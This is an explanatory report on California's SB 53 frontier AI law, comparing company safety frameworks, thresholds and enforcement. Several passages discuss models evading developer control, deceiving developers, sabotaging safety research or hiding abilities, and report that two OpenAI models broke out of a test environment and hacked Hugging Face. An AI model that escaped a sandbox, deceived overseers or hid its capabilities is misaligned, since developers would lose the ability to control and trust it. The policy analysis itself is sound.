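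The assisted cyberattack is the hardest case to classify, because human involvement is a matter of degree. A person might choose the target, approve two of an agent's 500 actions and ignore the rest. Whether the Act covers the attack could depend on whether that counts as meaningful supervision. The same $3 billion of damage could therefore fall outside the definition if the attacker supervised the agent more closely.

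Manipulation can qualify if the model uses it to commit a listed crime. For example, a model acting without human supervision that tricked a company into sending it $1.1 billion in one payment would commit theft by false pretense. Political propaganda would not qualify, even if it led to a riot that killed 60 people, unless the model had also evaded control or committed a listed crime.

Changes in share prices do not affect the calculation. If an agent stole $300 million from a bank and the bank's shares then lost $2 billion in value, only the $300 million would count. A theft of $1.2 billion would qualify regardless of what happened to the shares.

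### What developers have to consider

The Act requires a large frontier developer to describe, in a framework, its approach to setting and assessing the thresholds that identify models with potentially catastrophic capabilities, but it does not specify which scenarios to test. The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The Act defines a framework as a set of protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, so a framework that ignored a behavior listed in the Act altogether would be hard to defend.

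A developer should therefore be able to show that it considered weapons assistance, unsupervised cyberattacks, the other listed crimes and evasion of control, both for models it releases and for those it uses internally. It can conclude that a particular route to harm is not foreseeable or material, and the enacted text does not expressly require it to publish its reasons. The July version would have required it to explain why any models fell outside its safety protocol. Without published reasons for dismissing a risk, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the developer ruled it out or never examined it.

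Frameworks that companies wrote for their own purposes may not cover the whole legal definition. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework, which focused on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological weapons. The company considered only outcomes that were "instantaneous or irremediable," and based its thresholds on whether AI would "uniquely enable" a threat. The Act requires only a material contribution, and the harm need not be immediate or irreversible, so a theft of $1.2 billion counts even if the bank could eventually be repaid.

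Large developers have since published frameworks specifically for the Act. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes categories that overlap with OpenAI's, but neither company's categories exactly match those in the law.

| Behavior in the Act | OpenAI's category | Anthropic's category |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level help with CBRN weapons | CBRN | CBRN threats |
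| Unsupervised cyberattack | Cyber offense | Cyber offense |
| Unsupervised murder, assault, extortion or theft | Loss of control | No separate category in its summary; closest to sabotage and loss of control |
| Evading the control of a developer or user | Loss of control | Sabotage and loss of control |
| None | Harmful manipulation | None in its summary |

Both companies' cyber categories appear wider than the Act's. OpenAI includes models that make attacks easier for human criminals, so its assessments could cover the assisted attack in the table above, which falls outside the law. Its CBRN category covers all four types of weapon, but its safeguards mainly address biological and chemical threats. OpenAI explains that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that materials and specialized equipment are also major barriers. A CBRN entry in a company's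 report therefore does not show that the company tested for all four equally.

OpenAI wrote its framework to comply with the European Union's code of practice as well as the Act, which probably explains why the framework includes manipulation. The company describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on testing beforehand. It also has a Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic likewise has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy alongside its compliance framework. Anyone comparing a company's statements with the Act therefore has to check which document and definition the company is using.

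Companies may also consider a development catastrophic even if the Act does not name it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists four kinds of catastrophic risk, including automated research and development, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. Under the Act, automated research and development would matter only if it could lead to one of the listed behaviors, for example by producing a model that escapes its developer's control.

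The whistleblower chapter uses a slightly wider definition, with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model." An employee responsible for safety at a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic danger from a smaller model that the disclosure rules do not cover. The business groups objected that terms such as "specific and substantial danger," which the chapter uses to describe what employees may report, were too subjective. "Material" and "meaningful" in the definition itself are open to the same objection, and the Act gives no state agency power to define them by regulation.

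### The debate over breadth

Supporters of a narrow definition start from marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with older technology. The governor's working group recommended that policymakers focus on this added risk. The Assembly committee used it to justify the listed behaviors, arguing that each would have required expert knowledge before frontier models. The working group also found that evidence of loss of control and of help for novices seeking CBRN weapons had grown between March and June 2025, as quoted in a California State Senate press release.

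A short list also gives developers specific risks to test for. If the definition included every serious social harm, companies could fill their reports with easier subjects and say little about the rare events that might kill thousands. Other laws can deal with those social harms. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* points out that California already has laws against deceptive AI in elections, nonconsensual deepfakes and employment discrimination.

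Critics object that this approach neglects harms that people already suffer. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) describes skeptics who think that attention to extreme threats distracts from bias, fraud, environmental costs and disinformation. Eight members of Congress from California made a similar complaint about SB 1047 in 2024, adding job losses. Wiener called their argument "bad-faith whataboutism." The law firm Goodwin reads SB 53 as directed at catastrophic risk rather than bias, misinformation or privacy. The Assembly committee described mass manipulation, labor displacement and the danger of many hospitals and banks depending on the same flawed model, but the bill it was analyzing made none of these a catastrophic risk in its own right.

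The argument that other laws already cover a harm works well for discrimination and deepfakes, which specific statutes address. It is weaker for labor displacement or widespread dependence on one model, since these harms may result from many lawful decisions, with no single company responsible. Even so, a report on one model's release would provide little evidence of such effects, because they depend on how millions of people and businesses use AI over several years.

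The definition is harder to defend where it excludes disasters as large as those it includes. A model that helps a novice shut down a power grid adds as much danger when the novice supervises the attack as when the model works alone. Marginal risk does not explain why the definition covers human-directed biological attacks but not human-directed cyberattacks, or why it counts 60 deaths from an agent's crime but not 60 deaths from its mistake. Adding assisted cyberattacks and severe malfunctions would remove both inconsistencies and keep the law focused on catastrophes, although developers would have to assess more scenarios.

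*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the final version of the act also takes its definition of a critical safety incident from California, replacing an earlier one based on 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. New York's law is therefore unlikely to cover risks that California's definition leaves out.

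## Writing and following a frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how it deals with the risks the Act covers. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten matters that the framework must describe but sets no minimum standard for any of them, so each company in effect writes the rules that the Attorney General may later enforce against it.

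### The ten required contents

The Act requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each matter, so a short, general passage might comply. A stricter test is whether an outsider could later tell if the developer had done what it described. The table applies that test, and the sentences in its last column are invented.

| What the framework must describe | An adequate passage | An empty passage |
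|---|---|---|
| 1. Use of national and international standards and industry best practices | Names each standard and the company procedure that follows it | "Leading standards inform our work." |
| 2. Thresholds for potentially catastrophic capabilities, and how the company assesses them | Describes each dangerous ability, the tests for it and the results that would cross the threshold | "We watch closely for severe risks." |
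| 3. Mitigations based on those assessments | Pairs each threshold with the safeguards it triggers | "We respond to risks proportionately." |
| 4. Review of assessments and mitigations before deployment or extensive internal use | Names the reviewers, the evidence they need and what happens if safeguards fall short | "We consider safety before every launch." |
| 5. Use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations | States which models outsiders test, with what access and for how long | "We value outside perspectives." |
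| 6. Updates to the framework, and how the company decides that a model is substantially modified | Lists the events that trigger an update and the kinds of model change that require a new transparency report | "We revise this document as needed." |
| 7. Security of unreleased model weights | Names the kinds of attacker the company expects to stop, including insiders, and the controls against them | "We use industry-leading security." |
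| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Explains how staff detect an incident, who decides whether to report it and how quickly | "We have a robust response plan." |
| 9. Internal governance | Names the person or body in charge, who can overrule them and who checks their work | "Safety is everyone's responsibility." |
| 10. Catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that circumvent oversight | States which internal uses the company assesses, when it does so and how it watches for evasion | "The same values guide our internal work." |

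Real frameworks mix specific passages with general ones. For model weight security, OpenAI lists encryption, multi-factor authentication, approval by more than one person and detailed access logs, all of which an investigator could check. It also refers to an internal incident response plan with procedures for judging how serious an event is, but does not describe them. For AI risk management, it names ISO 42001, an international standard, and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, without tying either to a particular procedure.

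Passages on mitigations are often the weakest part of a framework. Amazon's safety policy, as quoted in METR's comparison of company policies, commits the development team to apply "appropriate safeguards" when a model crosses a critical threshold. Almost any response could satisfy that promise. Naming the safeguards in advance would let an outsider see whether the company had applied them.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows how specific such passages can be. According to METR's guide to frontier AI laws, the code calls for companies to name the kinds of attackers they will keep from stealing their models, and recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before its release. A company could make the same promises in its California framework, and they would then be enforceable under the Act.

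A framework that left out one of the ten matters would plainly violate the Act. A vague passage is much harder to challenge, because the company can argue that it did describe its approach.

### Publishing, following and changing the framework

The Act requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. Implementing the framework means putting the promised procedures in place, and complying means following them each time they apply. A company that promised a safety review board but never appointed one would have failed to implement its framework, even if it released no models that year. If it appointed the board but skipped the board's review for one model, it would have failed to comply.

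A company must publish its framework on its own website. Soon after Anthropic posted its framework in December 2025, one reader complained online that the page displayed it as images, with no easy way to copy the text or download the file. At the reader's request, Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, found the PDF by examining the page's network traffic. The Act does not mention file formats, so a document that anyone can open and read probably counts as published. Being able to copy the text still matters, because the easiest way to find a weakened commitment is to compare the old and new versions by computer.

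Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and update them "as appropriate." They do not have to change anything or publish the review, so an old date on a framework does not prove that the company missed a review. OpenAI promises an assessment at least every 12 months from the date the Act took effect, so the first is due by January 1, 2027.

A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Changing "outside experts will test every new model" to "may test" would clearly be material, while correcting a web address would not. The Act sets no quality standard for the justification, and a company can weaken its framework as often as it likes if it explains each change.

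The 30-day limit leaves a period when the published framework may be out of date. If a company dropped a safeguard on March 1, released a model on March 10 and published its revised framework on March 31, the public would spend three weeks judging the release by rules the company had already abandoned. The Act does not specify which version the company has to follow during that time.

Even so, the duty to explain changes addresses a known problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat.

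No agency routinely checks whether companies follow their frameworks. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

### How five companies' frameworks compare

Anthropic and OpenAI have each named a document as their framework under the Act. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the table uses the safety frameworks examined in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence collected up to June 3, 2026.

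| Company | Framework | Risk categories | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, March 2026 | Cyber offense; CBRN; harmful manipulation; sabotage and loss of control | Two tiers in each category, described in words |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Cyber offense; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Three tiers in each category except manipulation, described in words |
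| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | Critical levels for severe harm, lower levels for some lesser harms, and early alerts, all described in words |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | Cyber; chemical and biological; loss of control | Moderate, high and critical levels; some test scores for cyber and loss of control, none disclosed for chemical and biological risks |
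| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control | Numerical scores for chemical and biological risks and for loss of control |

Anthropic's December 2025 announcement did not list harmful manipulation, but the March 2026 framework has two tiers for it. In Google DeepMind's list, misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Most of the thresholds describe what a model can do. Anthropic's framework has a lower CBRN tier for known types of weapon and a higher one for new types. OpenAI's second CBRN tier covers a model that gives a novice meaningfully more help than the tools available in 2021 in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Because that baseline is fixed, the spread of capable chatbots since then does not make a new model look less dangerous. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds just below its critical levels,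 so that it has warning when a model may reach a critical level before the next assessment.

Test scores are easier to check, but only if they measure the right thing. Under Meta's framework, a model that scores below a set level on a simple group of cyber challenges counts as moderate risk or lower, and a model that scores higher is tested on harder challenges. An outsider with the score could confirm the rating. xAI also uses scores, but according to the Future of Life Institute, they measure the risk that remains after safeguards. The institute also says that xAI does not link the scores to particular threats or specify which safeguards apply when a model crosses a threshold.

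Some of these frameworks are narrower than the Act. xAI's covers events that could cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The Act's threshold is 50 deaths, so a company using xAI's definition could overlook an attack that killed 60 people. Meta's risk categories omit radiological and nuclear weapons. Its framework also covers only "net-new" risks, meaning outcomes that nobody could bring about in the same way without general-purpose AI. The Act requires only that a model contribute materially to the harm.

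Internal use receives less attention than public release. Anthropic's framework applies mainly to models deployed externally. Some internal uses may go through the same process, while others fall under separate procedures that the company is still developing. OpenAI's framework applies to internal use only "in some cases" and only to the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The Act gives that risk as one example of the dangers from internal use, so a framework that covered only that risk would miss others, such as an employee using an unreleased model to plan a biological attack.

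Google DeepMind added internal deployment to its framework in the latest update. Meta's critical level applies to continued development as well as release, so it could cover a model that only Meta's staff use. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to any deployment decision.

Promises of outside assessment are weaker still. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts," so it could release a model without outside testing and still comply with that passage. In practice it works with a range of outside testers, which is partly why the index's reviewers gave it the highest score for risk assessment. Anthropic provides for external review of its risk reports, but does so in its voluntary policy. The reviewers found no formal audit at Google DeepMind and no audit or oversight body in xAI's framework. The institute recommended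 that Meta set up a way to audit its framework.

### Keeping a voluntary policy beside the legal document

Anthropic still has its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and OpenAI still has its Preparedness Framework, both voluntary policies that predate the Act. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and the Frontier Governance Framework as a document that applies the relevant parts of that policy to specific laws.

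The older policies concern larger disasters. Anthropic's defines catastrophic risk as an extreme danger, such as a threat to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that might help someone kill 200 people could fall short of that definition but could still pose a catastrophic risk under the Act.

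A company can also abandon a voluntary promise without breaking its legal framework. When Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, it argued that the Act would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices. A new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company dropped its commitment to pause and turned some security measures into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because falling behind less careful companies would be bad for safety. It made the change openly and did not lower its existing safeguards. Still, the Act did not require Anthropic to justify the change, because the pause commitment was in the voluntary policy.

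OpenAI similarly divides its promises between two documents. In the Preparedness Framework, it promises to halt further development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The third cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework describes almost the same abilities, but that document doesn't expressly promise a halt. It says a model may be approved for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable, which suggests a pause in other cases without clearly requiring one.

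The boundary between the two documents is not always clear. For more detail on who decides about deployment, the Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI departed from that appendix, the Attorney General could argue that the reference had made the appendix part of the legal framework. OpenAI could reply that it had only told readers where to find more information.

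There are reasonable arguments for keeping a voluntary policy separate from the legal framework. A company that faced a penalty for missing any safety goal would set fewer goals, and a voluntary policy lets it try stricter methods before committing to them. The drawback is that some of the strongest promises have the least legal force, so it helps to check whether the legal framework repeats a promise made in a voluntary policy. Misleading statements about a voluntary policy can still have legal consequences, which is a separate question under the Act.

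### How researchers have graded the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the AI risk organization SaferAI, is the most detailed published grading of these frameworks. It scores 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement.

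Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers calculated that a company that adopted the highest-scoring existing practices on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score with every company's best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
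| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap was widest for governance, where companies can borrow methods from other industries. The median company scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audits. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept, because most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most also scored close to zero for looking for dangers outside their existing categories.

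These scores measure written commitments, not how carefully the companies actually work, since a company can follow good practices it has not promised or fail to follow ones it has. The standard is also much higher than the Act's, so a low score does not mean that a framework is unlawful. The most useful finding for the Act is that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to establish afterwards that they broke a promise.

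The Future of Life Institute published later grades in July 2026, based on the judgments of seven experts. Anthropic's safety framework received a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. The experts chose their own weights, so these grades cannot be converted into SaferAI's percentages. But SaferAI and the experts agree that Anthropic's commitments are the strongest, that few thresholds are numerical and that independent oversight is weak. The institute's reviewers also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause.

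The institute gave OpenAI a C+ after assessing its Preparedness Framework, not the document that now serves as the company's framework under the Act. The grade therefore does not apply to the promises that California can enforce.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public accusation that a company had broken its framework came about five weeks after the Act took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, this was the company's first launch treated as "High" in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but applied the label as a precaution.

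The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not applied all the safeguards that the label required. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the missing safeguards were those against misalignment. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

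The dispute was about when those safeguards applied. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model with a High cyber rating. OpenAI replied that they were needed only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous and objected that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

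Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It had no definitive way to measure this ability, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI was also more cautious about cyber ability, which it assumed was high without definitive evidence, than about long-range autonomy, which it ruled out based on these tests and judgments.

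OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the Act. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the accusation led to no public finding at the time.

OpenAI did not publish the Frontier Governance Framework until May 28, almost four months after the release. In an enforcement case, the Attorney General would first have had to establish that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legally binding framework in February. If it was not, OpenAI would have needed another published framework at the time to comply with the Act.

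If OpenAI's system card narrowed the conditions for the safeguards instead of only explaining what the framework already meant, it may have been a material change, which would have required a revised framework and a justification within 30 days. Companies could avoid this doubt by amending an unclear passage before a release instead of interpreting it afterwards.

The same safeguards came up again in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* that the models had worked independently for days. This weakened OpenAI's argument from February, but it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability then. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now.

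Several experts also thought that the July models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. But one route to that level requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston acknowledged that this wording left room for dispute, because the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had reached the Critical level, but promised a technical report after a review.

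### Why companies prefer vague commitments

To win a penalty for breach of a framework, the Attorney General has to prove what the company promised and that it broke that promise. Both were uncertain in the Codex dispute. A company can defend the reading of its own ambiguous rule that suits it, and if the rule depends on a model having an ability that nobody can measure well, an outsider will struggle to prove that the model had it.

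Precise promises carry the opposite risk. Suppose a company promises evaluators 20 working days with every new model, but gives them 18 before each of five releases. It has broken its framework five times, and could face up to $5 million in penalties if each release counts as a separate violation. A competitor that promises only "timely access" would have a much better defense, even if it gave evaluators just two days. The Act therefore gives companies a legal incentive to make their frameworks less specific.

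There are better reasons for some flexibility. A test that separates safe models from dangerous ones today may be useless in a year, and a company that had committed to it would have to keep running it or revise its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* accepts that discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain, but notes that it limits what outsiders can assess.

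That argument is strongest for technical thresholds and much weaker for procedures the company controls, such as who approves a release, how long evaluators have with a model and what records the company keeps. A company can be precise about these without predicting how AI will develop. In the Codex case, a rule specifying the test for autonomy and the result that would trigger the safeguards would have settled most of the dispute, even if the test was imperfect.

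Other states are also pushing developers to write more detailed frameworks. METR reports that New York's RAISE Act will require more detail from January 1, 2027. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they followed their frameworks. The auditor could examine internal records to see which safeguards a company had applied to a model like GPT-5.3-Codex, but would still have to decide what an ambiguous promise meant.

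## Choosing tests, thresholds and release conditions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) leaves nearly all decisions about testing and release to the company. Because a framework only "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" each required matter, a company can comply with a poor method as long as it explains that method. The company also chooses the capability thresholds, since the Act refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer."

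### What the developer decides

The text leaves six main decisions open:

- Which tests to run. The Act names no test and does not ask for separate ones on biology, cyberattacks or loss of control.
- How well to run them. The company decides how many attempts the model gets, how skilled the testers are, what tools they use and whether they switch off the safeguards first.
- What result is too dangerous. The company sets its own thresholds, in one tier or several.
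- Which safeguards are enough. The company must describe how it bases them on its test results, but the Act sets no minimum strength.
- Whether to use outside evaluators. The transparency report must state the extent of their involvement, which can be none.
- Whether to release the model. The framework must describe how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides, but the Act does not forbid a release after a bad review.

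Decisions about how to run a test can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of completing a hacking task each time it tries, and the company treats a success rate of 50 percent as dangerous. If testers allow one attempt per task, the model scores about 10 percent. If they allow ten independent attempts and count any success, it scores 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent, which is over the threshold. Allowing several attempts is more realistic, because real attackers can usually try more than once, but the Act permits either procedure.

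In its findings, the Legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting," but the Act's duties standardize only the subjects companies must cover, not the measurements. The Act encourages developers to match industry best practices in their transparency reports but does not require them to.

A company that plans fewer assessments will also have to disclose less, because its transparency reports and internal-use summaries cover only the assessments it carries out.

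Companies can choose strict rules for themselves. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on a model called Astra in August 2026 because it had concluded that Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks and wanted stronger security controls before continuing. OpenAI had set that threshold itself, and the Act would have allowed it to set a higher one.

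### Whether a company can decline to do something on the list

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in its September 2025 analysis that the bill would require developers to explain "whether and how they assess, mitigate, and manage catastrophic risks." On that reading, a company could lawfully state in its framework that it does not do one of these things.

SB 53 almost certainly doesn't require a company to use outside evaluators, because the company can truthfully report that the extent of their involvement was zero. CSIS also reads the final text as making outside assessment optional. A company could probably state that it follows no international standard, too.

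This reading is harder to accept for the central parts of a framework. A document stating that the company does not manage, assess or mitigate catastrophic risks would not meet the Act's definition of a framework. Other duties rule out further refusals. For example, a company cannot refuse to revisit its framework, because the Act separately requires a yearly review. The answer is less clear for thresholds. The Act is worded as if a company uses them, but a company that judged each model individually could argue that this was its approach.

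Courts can consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, but this one deserves limited weight. The same sentence, apart from the number of deaths, appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, which was written when the bill was worded differently. The July text would have required a developer to describe how, "if at all," it excluded models from its protocol, and "the extent to which, and how," it would use third parties. The enacted framework provisions contain neither phrase. A court could infer that the Legislature no longer wanted to accept a simple "no," or that it was only shortening the list. The second explanation is more likely because most of the September amendments made the bill less demanding.

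A plain refusal has some value to the public. Readers learn more from a company's statement that it uses no outside evaluators than from a statement that it welcomes outside perspectives.

### What the earlier bills would have required

Neither SB 1047 nor the July version of SB 53 named specific tests. Under SB 1047, as reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), developers would have chosen their own testing procedure, but they would have had to take "reasonable care" in testing whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes, or comparably grave harm. A court could therefore have found a developer's tests inadequate even if it had followed its own plan exactly.

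The July column in the table includes the changes that the committee proposed and Wiener accepted on July 16, 2025.

| Subject | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 in July 2025 | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Build the ability to shut a model down promptly before training it | Disclose whether the company can promptly shut down copies it controls | No mention |
| Unreasonably risky releases | Prohibited | Allowed, but the company must publish its reasons for each release and the limits of its assessments | Allowed; the framework describes how reviews enter into the decision |
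| Independent audits | Every year from 2026, with redacted reports published | Every year from 2030, with a summary for the Attorney General | None |
| Rulemaking | A state agency updates which models the law covers and sets rules for audits, with the Board of Frontier Models approving its regulations | The Attorney General may change which developers the law covers | The Department of Technology recommends changes to the Legislature |
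| Repeatable tests | Keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Describe how far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | No mention |

The shutdown requirement disappeared in two stages. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to stop training a model and to shut down every copy and modified version under their control, but Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. CSIS calls this "kill switch" one of the bill's most controversial provisions and notes that European lawmakers never seriously considered a similar one. The July version of SB 53 would have required only disclosure of shutdown capabilities, and only from developers that keep control of their models, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once others have copied it. The enacted text does not include this disclosure requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer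 Protection does not mention shutdown in its list of the September changes, but it says the amendments simplified the disclosure requirements.

The veto also ended SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, and Wiener did not revive it in SB 53. The ban would have covered a company's own use of a model as well as public release, but not training or "reasonable evaluation." Wiener told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, but the ban itself might not have applied, because OpenAI's models were undergoing an evaluation. His case is stronger for the bill's other duties, such as having a working way to shut a model down before training began.

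SB 53 originally did not require audits. The committee added them in July, arguing that a teacher would not let students grade their own exams, and delayed them until 2030 so that the small auditing industry could grow. Auditors would have checked whether a company had substantially complied with its protocol and listed any passages too unclear for them to tell, which would have given companies a direct reason to avoid vague promises. The September amendments removed the audits to satisfy the bill's opponents.

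The Attorney General lost rulemaking power at the same time, but that power covered only the definition of a covered developer. Even there, the Attorney General could not have added companies with fewer resources or less advanced models without a new law. No official could have used the power to set a test or a threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) came closer to allowing that. It would have required a state agency to issue regulations every year, subject to the new board's approval, and both bodies to write guidance on preventing unreasonable risks.

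### Two developers with the same model

Suppose two large frontier developers have identical models but different frontier AI frameworks. Both run the same 100-question test on handling dangerous viruses, and both models answer 60 questions correctly.

| | Stricter company | Looser company |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | 50 correct answers | 90 correct answers |
| Condition for release above the threshold | Safeguards stop at least 99 percent of dangerous requests in testing | "Appropriate safeguards" |
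| Is the model above the threshold? | Yes | No |
| Measured strength of safeguards | 98 percent | 40 percent |
| Does it comply with its framework if it releases the model? | No | Yes |

Both companies release their models. If each then receives 1,000 dangerous requests, the stricter company's model answers about 20 and the looser company's about 600. Yet the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million only from the stricter company, because only that company broke its framework.

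The stricter company could have avoided the violation by changing 99 percent to 98 percent before the release and publishing a justification or, more easily, by never promising a figure. The Act therefore gives companies a reason to promise less as well as to write vaguely, since even a precise threshold is easy to obey if it is set very high.

Several things weaken this incentive. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so a court might impose only a small one for missing a demanding target by one point. The Attorney General could also argue that a threshold of 90 is too high to identify models that "could pose a catastrophic risk," and that the looser company's framework therefore does not comply, but would need good evidence of what a score of 60 means in practice. Publication also puts pressure on companies, because customers, researchers and reporters can compare the two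 frameworks and ask why one company considers dangerous what the other does not.

The July bill would have limited the stricter company's liability. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer that unknowingly broke the law and created no material danger would have faced a penalty of at most $10,000, which it could have avoided for a first violation by fixing the problem within 30 days. A knowing violation that created no material danger would have carried a penalty of up to $100,000. The Legislature replaced these tiers with the single $1 million maximum.

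Neither set of penalties gives the looser company a reason to promise more. SB 1047 would have given it one. The bill would have required each developer's safety protocol to be good enough that following it would meet the duty of reasonable care, and it would have prohibited both companies from making unreasonably risky releases. The looser company would have faced greater legal risk because its safeguards were weaker.

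### How much discretion is justified

Supporters of discretion have a strong argument that legislators are unlikely to pick the right passing score if experts cannot agree on how to measure a danger. People who commented on the draft report from the governor's working group in March 2025 pointed to a lack of evaluation standards and to barriers that kept evaluators from accessing models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a related warning from the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by nearly 100 experts, that rules based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary. In the same passage, the report warned that waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared.

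Thresholds that companies choose can also produce useful warnings. The committee cited OpenAI's statement in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. It also cited Google's report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Both companies made these disclosures before California required them. Once a threshold is public, outside experts can test the model against it to check the company's result.

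The burden is small for a company that already works this way. Anthropic told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the bill would formalize what it and many competitors were already doing. Anthropic preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and argued that without the bill, competition could lead companies to cut safety programs and disclose less. Disclosure also had a political advantage. CSIS found that the most burdensome state proposals had failed while more modest ones became law.

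The Act puts companies on an equal footing only in disclosure, which weakens Anthropic's argument about competition. A company can still gain time by testing less or setting higher thresholds, as long as it describes what it does. CSIS describes the measures shared by most frontier AI laws as a minimum common denominator. It cites a 2025 finding by the Future of Life Institute that only three of seven leading firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. That finding predates the Act, but it shows how uneven testing was when companies decided for themselves how much to test, as they still do under the Act.

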